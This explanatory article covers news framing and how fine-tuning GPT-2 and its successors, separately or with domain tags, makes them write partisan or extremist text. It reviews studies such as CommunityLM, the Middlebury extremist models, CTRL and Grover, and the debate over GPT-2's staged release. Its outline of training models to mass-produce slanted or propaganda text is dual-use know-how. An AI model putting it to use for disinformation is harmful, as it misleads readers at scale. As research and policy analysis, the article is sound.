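# Fine-tuning GPT-2 and its successors to write with a chosen frame, and the risk of cheap slanted text

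## What are framing and GPT-2?

Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue a text makes prominent. A newspaper can report the same immigration bill as a question of public cost, legal rights or crime. GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The American company OpenAI announced it in February 2019. After its first training on a large general collection of text, such a model can be fine-tuned, or trained again much more briefly, on articles that share a frame or a party line. It then tends to write in the same manner. Researchers have used fine-tuning to rewrite news automatically, and it could also make slanted text cheap to produce in bulk.

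### Frames in the news

Much of the later research starts from a definition by the political communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text. Salience is how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is to an audience, and writers can raise it by placing a point early, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol. A writer can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a frame need not do all four. Entman gives the example of the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters who used it presented civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels for them and commended US support for the other side.

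De Vreese (2005), in *News framing*, shortened the definition to "an emphasis in salience of different aspects of a topic". Chen, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Neural Sentence-Level Reframing of News Articles*, adopted that wording when they trained models to change the frame of a news sentence. They also cited a 2007 review by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman for the claim that media use framing to reorient how people think. Entman had already located frames in both the text and the receiver, as well as in the communicator and the surrounding culture. A program that rewrites news can change only the text, and Entman warned that a frame in a text does not necessarily shape a reader's thinking. Experiments have since measured how often it does.

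Some frames apply to only one issue. De Vreese cites a study that sorted American coverage of the national budget deficit into "talk", "fight", "impasse" and "crisis", which would be of little use for describing a story about tobacco. De Vreese calls other frames, such as conflict or economic consequences, generic because they appear in stories on almost any subject. Chen and colleagues worked with four generic frames: economics, legality, crime, and a combined frame for policy and politics. These frames came from the Media Frames Corpus, a collection of US news articles in which people had marked the frames by hand. Reframing here means rewriting a text to stress a different aspect of the same issue.

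Scholars also use the word "framing" in a narrower sense. Brugman (2025) distinguishes the two uses in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*. Equivalence framing puts the same fact in different words, such as saying that two-thirds of voters favour a policy or that one-third are against it. It can also change the scale, as when a reporter turns ten evictions a day into 3,650 a year. Emphasis framing shifts the focus to a different aspect of the issue, for instance from what homelessness costs the emergency services to how it affects children.

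The best-known demonstration of equivalence framing is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman recounts. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the researchers instead said that 400 people would die under that same option, 22 percent chose it.

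Some researchers want to reserve the word "framing" for cases like this, because only the wording changes. With emphasis framing the content changes too, and the effect becomes hard to distinguish from related ones, such as the power of news to decide which issues people think about. Two points weaken the case for the narrow use. Brugman cites Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, who argued that logically equivalent wordings can still carry different information. For example, a speaker who chooses "two-thirds in favour" hints at a view of the policy. De Vreese adds that few political issues reduce to two identical scenarios. People who argue about oil drilling talk about different subjects, such as petrol prices, jobs, the environment or dependence on foreign energy. About nine in ten of the frames in political framing experiments have been emphasis frames, according to a review that Brugman co-wrote.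 Chen and colleagues' reframing is also emphasis framing.

### Slanted and true

An invented news item shows how far emphasis alone can carry a text. Suppose that the council of a town named Millbrook has voted 6–3 to install 40 speed cameras, at a cost of $2.1 million. The town expects to collect $3 million a year in fines. Each fine will go to the car's owner, whoever was driving, and last year a judge struck down a similar rule in a nearby town. Also last year, speeding drivers killed 11 people in Millbrook. Three reporters with these facts in their notebooks could write:

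| Frame | Report |
|---|---|
| Economic | Car owners in Millbrook can expect to pay $3 million a year in new fines after the council voted 6–3 to install 40 speed cameras. The cameras themselves will cost the town $2.1 million. |
| Legality | Millbrook will fine car owners for speeding even when somebody else was driving. The council approved the plan 6–3. Last year a judge struck down a similar rule in a nearby town. |
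| Crime | Speeding drivers killed 11 people in Millbrook last year. The council has now voted 6–3 to put up 40 cameras and catch offenders. |

Every statement in the table is true of Millbrook, but someone who reads only the economic report won't learn about the deaths, and someone who reads only the crime report won't learn that the plan might fail in court. Entman thought such omissions could guide an audience as much as what a writer includes.

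A frame is different from a stance, which is a position for or against something. The economic report above leans against the cameras, but a supporter could use the same frame to write about the hospital bills that fewer crashes would save. Slant is a consistent lean toward one side, and it can come from framing or from other choices, such as wording. Chen and colleagues mention a reporter for a left-leaning outlet who writes "undocumented worker" in place of "illegal aliens". Both terms refer to the same people, but the first suggests a discussion of the economics of hiring them, and the second a discussion of crime and deportation. Slant does not require falsehoods, which are statements that do not match the facts, such as a report of 20 deaths in Millbrook. A newspaper that covered the cameras only in terms of the fines would be slanted even if everything it printed was accurate.

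Fact-checkers usually compare one statement at a time with the evidence. This catches the false claim of 20 deaths, but all three reports in the table pass, because they differ in the order of their facts and in what they leave out. A checker also cannot rate a stance such as "the council was right" as true or false, because it is a judgement.

Fact-checking can also miss an omission that runs through months of reporting. Entman argues that in the debate before the 1991 Gulf War, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, war soon or sanctions with war likely later, and left out negotiation. A checker could have read every line of that coverage and found nothing to correct, and the reporters could have followed every rule of objective journalism. Some checkers do flag stories for missing context, but they have to decide which aspects a story should have included, and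 people who disagree about the issue will often disagree about that too.

### Predicting the next token

A language model gives a probability to any piece of text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Write a text $x$ as a sequence of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole text into a product of small predictions, and Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, start from this formula:

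$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. A program that can compute these factors can both score a text and write one.

During training the model works through real text and, at every position, spreads its probability over all the tokens that might come next. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, added up over the text:

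$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. A toy model might assign only three possible next words to "The cameras will", giving "cost" a probability of 0.6, "catch" 0.3 and "violate" 0.1. The loss at that position is 0.51 if the article continues with "cost" and 2.30 if it continues with "violate". Training then shifts the weights a little to make the word that occurred more probable, and repeats this over billions of tokens. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a model can lower it just as well by predicting an inaccurate sentence in the training text as an accurate one.

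Researchers often report the exponential of the average loss per word, which is called perplexity. A perplexity of 17 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 17 equally likely words.

To write, the program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting named temperature, $T$, controls how much the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If $z_j$ is the model's raw score for token $j$, the program draws that token with probability

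$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j / T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k / T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the toy probabilities stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At $T = 0.7$ they become 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05, and at $T = 2$ they flatten to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Raising the temperature therefore makes the text more varied and less predictable, with more mistakes. OpenAI published GPT-2 samples at temperatures of 1 and 0.7, and others drawn from only the 40 most likely tokens at each step.

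### GPT-2 and the models of 2026

GPT-2 is a Transformer, a type of neural network in which the computation at each position can use all the earlier positions in the text. It comes in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion parameters (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Older papers often give 117 and 345 million for the two smallest because OpenAI initially miscounted. The smallest has 12 layers and the largest has 48. All four use a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, in which common words tend to have their own token and rarer ones are split into pieces. They can take in 1,024 tokens at a time, enough for a news article of ordinary length.

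Radford and colleagues trained the models on WebText, slightly over 8 million documents totaling 40 gigabytes of text. To get pages that somebody had found worth reading, they followed links from the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users. Larger models predicted text better. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 37.5 for the smallest model to 17.5 for the largest, without any training on that set. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that the writing still had problems such as repetition, abrupt changes of topic and fires that burn under water, and that about half the samples were reasonable even on topics that the training data covered well.

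OpenAI at first released only the smallest GPT-2 model, partly because it feared people would use the larger ones to generate fake news. It released the largest nine months later. Anyone with suitable hardware could then download the full model and train it further, which helps explain why so many early experiments on slanted text used it.

GPT-2 is tiny by the standards of 2026. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. That is more than 1,800 times as many as the largest GPT-2 has. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, but that is still nearly 70 times the largest GPT-2's total. In October the French company Mistral released the weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters, as Stanciuc (2026) reported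 in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Kimi K3's licence allows fine-tuning, so developers can apply the technique that researchers tried on GPT-2 to a far more capable model.

Pretraining is the long first round of training on a large general collection of text such as WebText. In this round, a model learns grammar, much of its factual knowledge and the patterns of many kinds of writing.

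Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of text, in the simplest case with the same loss. This changes the weights, so the model keeps its new way of writing each time it is used. In 2019, for example, OpenAI described a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews that could write a review for a given product category and star rating.

In prompting, the user supplies text and the model continues it, and the model's weights don't change. OpenAI described GPT-2 as "chameleon-like" because its continuations took on the style and content of the prompt. A prompt that includes a few worked examples is called a few-shot prompt.

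### Where the two subjects meet

Frames leave traces in a text. Entman's list of them includes the presence or absence of certain keywords, stock phrases and sources. De Vreese adds headlines, opening paragraphs and the selection of quotations, and treats the rest of a story as core facts. He describes one experiment in which researchers varied an article's frame by rewriting only its opening and closing paragraphs. Software can detect such traces. In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe a family of methods that discover frames by searching a body of text for regularities, with few or no categories fixed beforehand.

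Training with the next-token loss pushes a model to learn any regularity that improves its predictions, and a frame improves them a good deal. Once an article has opened with fines and budgets, "cost" is a better guess than "violate". A model can also learn what an outlet tends to omit. If a thousand articles about speed cameras hardly mention deaths, a model fine-tuned on them will give "deaths" a low probability in that context. Each token the model generates becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one, so a first sentence in one frame makes a second sentence in that frame more likely.

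It is less clear how much of a frame lies in such regularities. In a study by Kunjar and colleagues of 3,314 American news articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic, human coders identified the frames consistently better than generative models did. Part of a frame seems to depend on meaning that no fixed set of phrases captures. Still, recognising a frame is a different task from writing in one, and a model can learn the phrasing and omissions of a thousand articles without being able to name the frame they share.

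## How does fine-tuning on slanted text change what GPT-2 writes?

Fine-tuning GPT-2 on one camp's text makes it more likely to use the words that camp favours and less likely to use the alternatives. The training data doesn't need to include a statement of the camp's beliefs or labels on slanted sentences, because the slant is already in the chosen text.

### The procedure

A developer first collects text from the camp. The developer needs a rule for deciding who belongs to it, based on, for example, which outlet published an article or which politicians a social media user follows. The developer then removes unwanted text such as web addresses and splits the rest into tokens with GPT-2's existing vocabulary.

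Training then continues from the pretrained weights with the same next-token loss, one small batch of texts at a time. Each pass through the collection is called an epoch. Too few epochs leave the model's writing mostly unchanged, while too many make it reproduce its training text. The fine-tuned model is the same size as the original, runs on the same software and still generates text by continuing a prompt.

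Suppose that the pretrained model, given the prompt "The new speed cameras are a", assigns a probability of 0.04 to "trap" and 0.12 to "safeguard". A developer fine-tunes it on articles by opponents of the cameras, many of whom write "trap" at this point. The loss there is $-\ln 0.04$, or 3.22. The slope of the loss with respect to each word's raw score $z_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - y_j$$

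where $p_j$ is the word's current probability and $y_j$ is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for every other word. The slope is therefore −0.96 for "trap" and 0.12 for "safeguard". Training moves the scores against their slopes, so it pushes "trap" up hard and pushes "safeguard" down about one-eighth as hard. (In a real network the push reaches the scores through the weights, which makes the arithmetic messier.) After many such steps the toy model might look like this:

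| Next word | Probability before | Probability after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trap | 0.04 | 0.16 | 3.22 | 1.83 |
| safeguard | 0.12 | 0.06 | 2.12 | 2.81 |
| all other words | 0.84 | 0.78 | | |

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, "safeguard" would have become less likely even if its own score hadn't changed. Raising "trap" from 0.04 to 0.16 leaves 0.84 for all the other words instead of 0.96, which alone would lower "safeguard" from 0.12 to 0.105. The rest of its fall, to 0.06, happens because fine-tuning also lowers its score. Out of 1,000 continuations, the original model would produce about 40 with "trap" and 120 with "safeguard", while the fine-tuned model would produce about 160 with "trap" and 60 with "safeguard".

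Small shifts like these multiply over a text. By the chain rule, if a passage contains three slanted words and each is four times as likely in its place as before, the three together are 64 times as likely. The shifts also spread to prompts that the training articles never contained. The model computes all its scores from one shared set of weights, so a change that raises the score of "trap" after "The new speed cameras are a" will usually raise it after "Millbrook's cameras are nothing but a" too. Only experiments can show how far a model goes beyond repeating its training text.

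### Two parties on Twitter

Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2022), in *CommunityLM*, trained one GPT-2 on tweets by Republicans and another on tweets by Democrats. They started with about 1.07 million active American Twitter users and counted as Democrats those who followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones. The threshold for Republicans was two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones, because Twitter had fewer Republican users. The researchers kept tweets from January 2019 to 10 April 2020, dropped the shortest ones and randomly removed tweets from the larger Democratic collection until the two were the same size. This left 4,759,441 tweets, or about 100 million words, for each party.

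They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, for 10 epochs on a GeForce GTX 1080, an Nvidia graphics card sold for gaming. They then looked at how each model continued the words "Dr. Fauci is a". Anthony Fauci, an immunologist, was the US government's best-known adviser on covid-19.

| Rank | Republican model | Democratic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | liar (2.96%) | hero (10.36%) |
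| 2 | joke (2.67%) | true (3.63%) |
| 3 | hero (2.13%) | national (2.08%) |
| 4 | doctor (1.62%) | physician (2.06%) |
| 5 | great (1.61%) | great (1.93%) |

The Democratic model is nearly five times as likely as the Republican model to call Fauci a "hero," but "hero" is also third on the Republican model's list, where the top word, "liar," has a probability of less than 3 percent. A single answer from the Republican model could easily praise Fauci. The slant is a difference in probabilities, so measuring it takes many answers.

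Jiang and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 answers to each prompt from each model and used a separate program to rate each answer as negative, neutral or positive. They predicted that the party whose model had the higher average rating liked the subject more. They checked these predictions against the American National Election Studies, an academic survey that asked 3,080 adults in April 2020 to rate 16 public figures and 14 groups, including labor unions, big business and feminists, on a scale from 0 to 100. All the tweets were posted before the survey or on its first day, so the models could not have picked up reactions to its results.

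With prompts of the form "Joe Biden is the", the fine-tuned models named the right party for 97.3 percent of the 30 people and groups, averaged over five runs. The researchers tried four wordings of the prompt and compared several other methods:

| Method | Accuracy with worst prompt | Accuracy with best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, prompted to answer as a Democrat or Republican | 72.0% | 77.3% |
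| GPT-3 Curie, prompted in the same way | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| GPT-2 design, trained from scratch on the tweets | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on the tweets | 84.7% | 97.3% |

For the two prompted models, the researchers put "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think" before each prompt and did not change the weights. GPT-3 Curie is a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger 2020 successor to GPT-2.

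Democrats gave the higher rating to 21 of the 30 items, so a program that always answered "Democrats" would score 70 percent. Prompting GPT-2 without fine-tuning did barely better. The small model evidently needed training on the tweets, and the tweets alone produced most of the improvement, since a version trained on them from scratch got only about two fewer items right than the fine-tuned one. Jiang and colleagues think pretraining helped because it had already taught GPT-2 something about the people named in the prompts.

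The fine-tuned models won by only about one item out of 30, or 3.3 percentage points. They averaged about 29 correct with the best of four prompts on the same 30 items. Searching the real tweets for each person's surname or each group's name and averaging the ratings of the matches got 28 right, as did the best GPT-3 prompt. When given only a name, the fine-tuned models often continued with question marks or another user's handle, and their accuracy dropped to 84.7 percent. With the best prompt, though, their miss was a close case, "White people", a group that Republicans and Democrats rated within six points of each other.

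The researchers also checked the answers to their best prompt and found 65 percent of the Republican model's and 70 percent of the Democratic model's among the training tweets. This repetition does little harm to an opinion survey, since a repeated tweet is still something a person in the camp wrote. It matters more to a propagandist who wants new text in bulk. It also helps explain why a plain search of the tweets came so close.

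To reduce repetition, Jiang and colleagues recommend training for fewer epochs and avoiding greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. They are inconsistent about which decoding method they used themselves. They say in one place that it was greedy, which would have produced the same answer 1,000 times, and in another that they sampled at a temperature of 1.

They built the models to help Americans understand the other party and leave their echo chambers, but describe them as a starting point that cannot replace talking to a community's members. They also warn against drawing conclusions from a single generated tweet. Even the averages reflect Twitter more than the electorate. For example, both models ranked Andrew Yang, a minor candidate for the 2020 Democratic nomination, surprisingly high. A researcher can use such a model to learn how a group talks about a subject without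 reading five million tweets, but someone else could use the same model to post in that group's voice.

### What OpenAI held back

CommunityLM used the smallest GPT-2, the only size OpenAI released at first. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the three larger models, the training data and the training code. It feared fake news, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, spam and phishing. It argued that such models, together with earlier advances in synthetic images and audio, were making disinformation campaigns cheaper. OpenAI knew that other researchers could build their own version, but it hoped the delay would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

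In May OpenAI settled on what it called a staged release. It published the 355-million-parameter model that month, the 774-million model in August and the full 1.5-billion model in November, and watched for misuse between releases. It gave outside researchers early access to the larger models. According to Solaiman and colleagues, a team at Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, one at the University of Oregon looked for bias, and one at the University of Texas at Austin tested how well software could detect the model's output after fine-tuning. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, partners had to show OpenAI a manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block it only on safety grounds.

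The fourth partner was the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California. Its researchers Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie wanted to know whether an extremist group could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Solaiman and colleagues included the Center's October 2019 report as an appendix.

### Four extremist models

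The Middlebury team collected manifestos, speeches, magazine issues and works of political theory from four groups: white supremacists, jihadist Islamists, Marxist-Leninists and anarchists. They fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 on each group's texts and prompted each model with "The greatest danger facing the world today is". They then used the last sentence of each output as the next prompt, did this three times, and joined the four passages into one text. They made about 50 such texts with each model, plus several dozen without any prompt.

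To judge whether the texts stuck to an ideology, the team looked for words that were frequent in one model's output and rare in the others'. The original GPT-2 wrote about a mix of topics, while each fine-tuned model's distinctive words matched the text it was fine-tuned on. The team also used an algorithm to sort the texts into four topics by vocabulary, and these largely matched the four ideologies. A second sorting method worked less well, and none of its topics clearly matched the far right. The team concluded that GPT-2 picks up the nuances of an ideology fairly quickly and can write consistently within it.

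Their word counts show only that a model has acquired a movement's vocabulary, and a text can use that vocabulary while arguing against the movement. In at least one output, the white supremacist model attacked the movement's positions for several lines before returning to its side. The researchers traced the lapse to a source text that sets out its opponents' arguments in order to rebut them. The next-token loss treats a sentence the author quotes to rebut the same as one the author believes, so a model trained on polemics will also learn some of the other side's arguments.

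Another doubt is that some of the consistency the Middlebury team measured may be plain copying. They trained for 500 epochs, a number they chose to prevent overfitting, which is learning the training text so closely that the model does badly on anything else. CommunityLM used only 10 epochs on a far larger collection, yet most of the answers its authors checked were copies. The Middlebury team did not report how much of their output repeated the sources.

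In their follow-up study of GPT-3, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) discussed the limits of their earlier models more openly. The white supremacist model had taken 10 to 12 hours to train on a modest rented machine, chosen to match the resources of a group without state backing. It answered most prompts convincingly, but everything it wrote sounded like a manifesto, even when a forum post or a news comment would have been more useful to a recruiter. They also could not easily convert a model trained on one ideology to another. Tagged training, in which each text carries a marker of its source, avoids this problem. With GPT-3 they needed no fine-tuning, because a few sample posts in the prompt were enough to set both the ideology and the format.

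The 2019 report did not test the texts on readers, although the centre planned a survey of extremism experts and laypeople. Other researchers later ran such an experiment, published as *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*. They generated imitation forum posts by incels, an online subculture of men hostile to women, and paragraphs in the style of Islamic State magazines, then asked specialists how credible they were. The fakes scored high and confused leading experts. These results are better evidence than any word count that a model can reproduce the speech of a closed group, though credible text is not necessarily effective.

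CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reviewed this line of work and found that researchers broadly agreed the models were too imperfect to produce propaganda with one click. The danger they agreed on was that fewer people could produce more of it in less time. That fits the Middlebury results, in which a person still had to gather the texts, run the training and throw out the passages that argued for the opposing side.

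### The dispute over the release

In February 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment. OpenAI had also let a few journalists use the full model before academics could, and headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. EFF objected to OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means that a researcher keeps a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. Nobody could fix society's exposure to fake text that way, and OpenAI had set no date for a full release.

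Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that governments have to restrict the first kind, but that the second loses most of its power once people know about it. Stalin could have his enemies erased from photographs, in Zhang's view, because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done little damage because everybody knows what it does. Zhang also thought that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for a malicious user to publish unedited. He later added a correction saying that he had linked to the wrong page of raw samples, and that the right ones were much closer in quality to those OpenAI had picked out. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, questioned both the comparison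 with Photoshop and the common belief that wider access to AI is good in itself.

The comparison with photo editing suits forgery better than slant. Someone who knows that photographs can be edited can doubt a photograph, and someone who knows about GPT-2 can doubt a quotation or an event that no other source reports. But a slanted article may contain nothing false, as with the three reports from Millbrook, and a reader who is generally wary of machine-written text still won't know which facts are missing.

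Both camps agreed that others could rebuild GPT-2 but disagreed about what that implied. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated that training a full-size copy within a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps double that after trial and error. In August 2019 Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published a replica trained at Brown University, in *OpenGPT-2*. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on replication being difficult and expensive, and their own model was evidence that it was neither. Solaiman and colleagues recount that Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, had also planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI had wanted to start a discussion, and could count his decision as a success.

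OpenAI believed that releasing the model needed to be justified. Its researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage said in a panel discussion that they were not confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones, VentureBeat reported. On the same panel, Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, called OpenAI's approach counterproductive.

Neither side of the debate over withholding GPT-2 said much about fine-tuning, though it weakens the case for withholding at least as much as replication does. OpenAI held back the larger models because they wrote more coherent text without further training. But a group that wanted partisan text could fine-tune the small public model on its own material, as CommunityLM later showed for tweets. Long articles would have been harder, since the small model's text becomes incoherent sooner.

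When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it said that people could fine-tune it for misuse, and cited the Middlebury work. It released the model anyway for two main reasons. First, people surveyed by the Cornell team rated the largest model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next largest, which was already public (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). Second, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

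Solaiman and colleagues give the details behind that second finding. OpenAI had monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which had died down by mid-May, among people who showed little technical understanding, and it found no one sharing malicious code. Such monitoring catches amateurs, but the report concedes that it could have missed criminal groups and states. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release mainly affects people with low or moderate skills, and that misusing a language model would take less skill and money over time.

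Nine quiet months can't settle the dispute, because we would expect them whether the delay had worked or there had been little to fear. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) notes that the feared harms never appeared and that the industry did not adopt staged release. Companies instead tested their models, added safeguards and then released them, until April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In an essay quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, compared the GPT-2 decision to a problem traders face, which is that they can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

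The forecast about skill and money has held up well. By 2024 Willison put the cost of training a GPT-2-class model from scratch at around $20. As of December 2026, the largest GPT-2 is still free to download from Hugging Face's *openai-community/gpt2-xl* page. The page also includes an instruction for fine-tuning the model, which a visitor can paste into a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code by itself. The visitor then only has to tell the agent which dataset to train on.

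## How do domain tags let one model write in several voices?

A domain tag is a marker that a developer puts in front of each training text to name its source, style or leaning. The model learns to predict each word from the tag and the words before it. When a user later picks a tag, the model writes like the texts that carried it. One model can therefore write in many voices, whereas Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 for each party.

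### Training on tagged text

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, described the best-known early model of this kind, which they built at the software company Salesforce. They call the tags control codes. If $c$ is the code and $x$ is a text made of the tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the chain rule needs only one addition:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, c)$$

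The loss for one text changes in the same way:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, c)$$

Training adds this up over all the texts, each with its own code. The model needs no new parts, because the code is the first token in the sequence.

Suppose a training collection holds equal numbers of articles from two Millbrook newspapers. The word after "The new speed cameras are a" is "trap" 16 percent of the time in the first paper and 2 percent of the time in the second. Without tags, the model's best prediction is the average, 9 percent, which matches neither paper. With a tag for each paper, the model can lower its loss by predicting 16 percent after the first tag and 2 percent after the second.

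CTRL has 1.63 billion parameters, slightly more than the largest GPT-2, and learned from 140 gigabytes of text. Keskar and colleagues used more than 50 codes and took them from labels that the text already had. Some codes name a broad source, such as Wikipedia, Books or News. Most name a forum on Reddit, so Politics, Christianity and Conspiracy each have their own code. A second code can narrow the first, as when a star rating follows Reviews, and a few codes call up a task such as translation. The same prompt continues very differently under different codes:

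| Prompt | Code | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| A knife | Horror | "handle pulled through the open hole in the front" |
| A knife | Reviews | "is a tool and this one does the job well" |
| My neighbor is | Relationships | "a jerk and I don't know what to do" |
| My neighbor is | Legal | "threatening to sue me for not letting him use my pool" |

For ordinary web pages, Keskar and colleagues used the page's address as the code. A news address often contains the outlet, date, section and a short version of the headline, so it works as several tags at once. Users can also invent addresses. The researchers made up a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. The model wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair for 2007, Barack Obama and David Cameron for 2014, and Donald Trump and Theresa May for 2018. A made-up headline about a star being spotted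 produced a story about an astronomical discovery under CNN's address and one about a sighting of the actor Winona Ryder under an entertainment site's address. The tags did not make the stories accurate, as the 2007 address was dated September and Blair had left office in June.

### Tags for news

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, designed a set of tags for news. Their model, Grover, has the same architecture as GPT-2, but they trained it from scratch on 120 gigabytes of news articles. They split each article into five fields (outlet, date, authors, headline and body) and marked the start and end of each field with special tokens. A user can fill in some of the fields and have the model write the others. To prepare the model for missing fields, the researchers randomly left out individual fields 10 percent of the time, and everything except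 the body 35 percent of the time. Filling in all the other fields lowered perplexity on the body by 0.6 to 0.9 points, to 8.7 for the largest model. The gain is modest, probably because the first few paragraphs of an article already reveal most of what the tags contain.

A developer can also add tags to a pretrained GPT-2 by extending its vocabulary with one new token per tag. Each token in the smallest GPT-2 has a vector of 768 numbers, and the new tokens' vectors mean nothing until fine-tuning adjusts them. The developer puts the matching tag before each text and trains with the usual loss, shuffling the sources together because a model trained on one source after another drifts toward the latest. An outlet's ordinary name can also serve as its tag, and GPT-2 will already have learned something about it in pretraining.

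In *Viable Threat on News Reading*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned both separate models and a tagged one on American political news. They took 139,668 articles from 15 outlets and used a program to score each article's lean from −42 (far left) to +42 (far right). They fine-tuned one small GPT-2 on 85,664 left-leaning articles and another on 44,004 right-leaning ones. They also fine-tuned a single Grover on both sets, with its usual fields as tags. Under a Breitbart tag, Grover wrote a hostile piece about the activist Shaun King that scored +14, and under a CNN tag it wrote a report about Trump playing golf that scored −11.

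The two designs produced about equally fluent text. When 80 people compared pairs of short excerpts, they mistook the machine-written one for the human one 49 percent of the time with GPT-2 and 46 percent with Grover. The evidence on slant is weaker. Twenty-four of the participants judged which way generated excerpts leaned, and they agreed with the scoring program only 63 percent of the time. Since that program had also sorted the training articles, the models may partly have learned its quirks. But the excerpts were only three or four sentences long, and Gupta and colleagues found that the program rated longer texts as more biased. They did not report the participants' judgements of slant separately for the two designs, so we can't tell from the study which one slants better.

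### One model or several

A tagged model should make better use of scarce data than separate models would. Opposing newspapers share a language, a set of public figures and the conventions of news writing, so one model can learn these from both and use the tag only to account for the differences.

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested this with geography instead of politics. They trained some news models on a single continent and others on four continents together. Each model was trained on 41.9 billion tokens, so the four-continent models got much less text from each region. When the researchers put the web address, country and continent before each article, the four-continent model predicted news from every region better than an identical model without tags, and came close to matching the single-continent models. The web address alone gave nearly all of the benefit.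 When the researchers left a continent out of the training data, predictions for its news got worse with or without tags.

Small political groups therefore still need enough text of their own. Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025), in *ParliaBench*, fine-tuned five open-weight models on 447,778 speeches from the British Parliament, labelling each with the speaker's party, political orientation and chamber, the topic, and the section of the debate. They dropped every affiliation with fewer than 1,000 speeches, which left 11 of 28. To measure how well a generated speech fitted a party, they compared it with the average of that party's real speeches. Four of the five fine-tuned models did significantly better than the original models, which were given the same labels in their prompts.

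The scores for the Conservatives and Labour, who gave 83 percent of the speeches, were stable across the models. Scores for smaller groups varied more, only partly because of their size. One model scored 0.664 on a scale of 0 to 1 for the bishops who sit in the House of Lords, while another scored 0.436 for unaffiliated members. The bishops have a recognisable way of speaking, but unaffiliated members may have little else in common.

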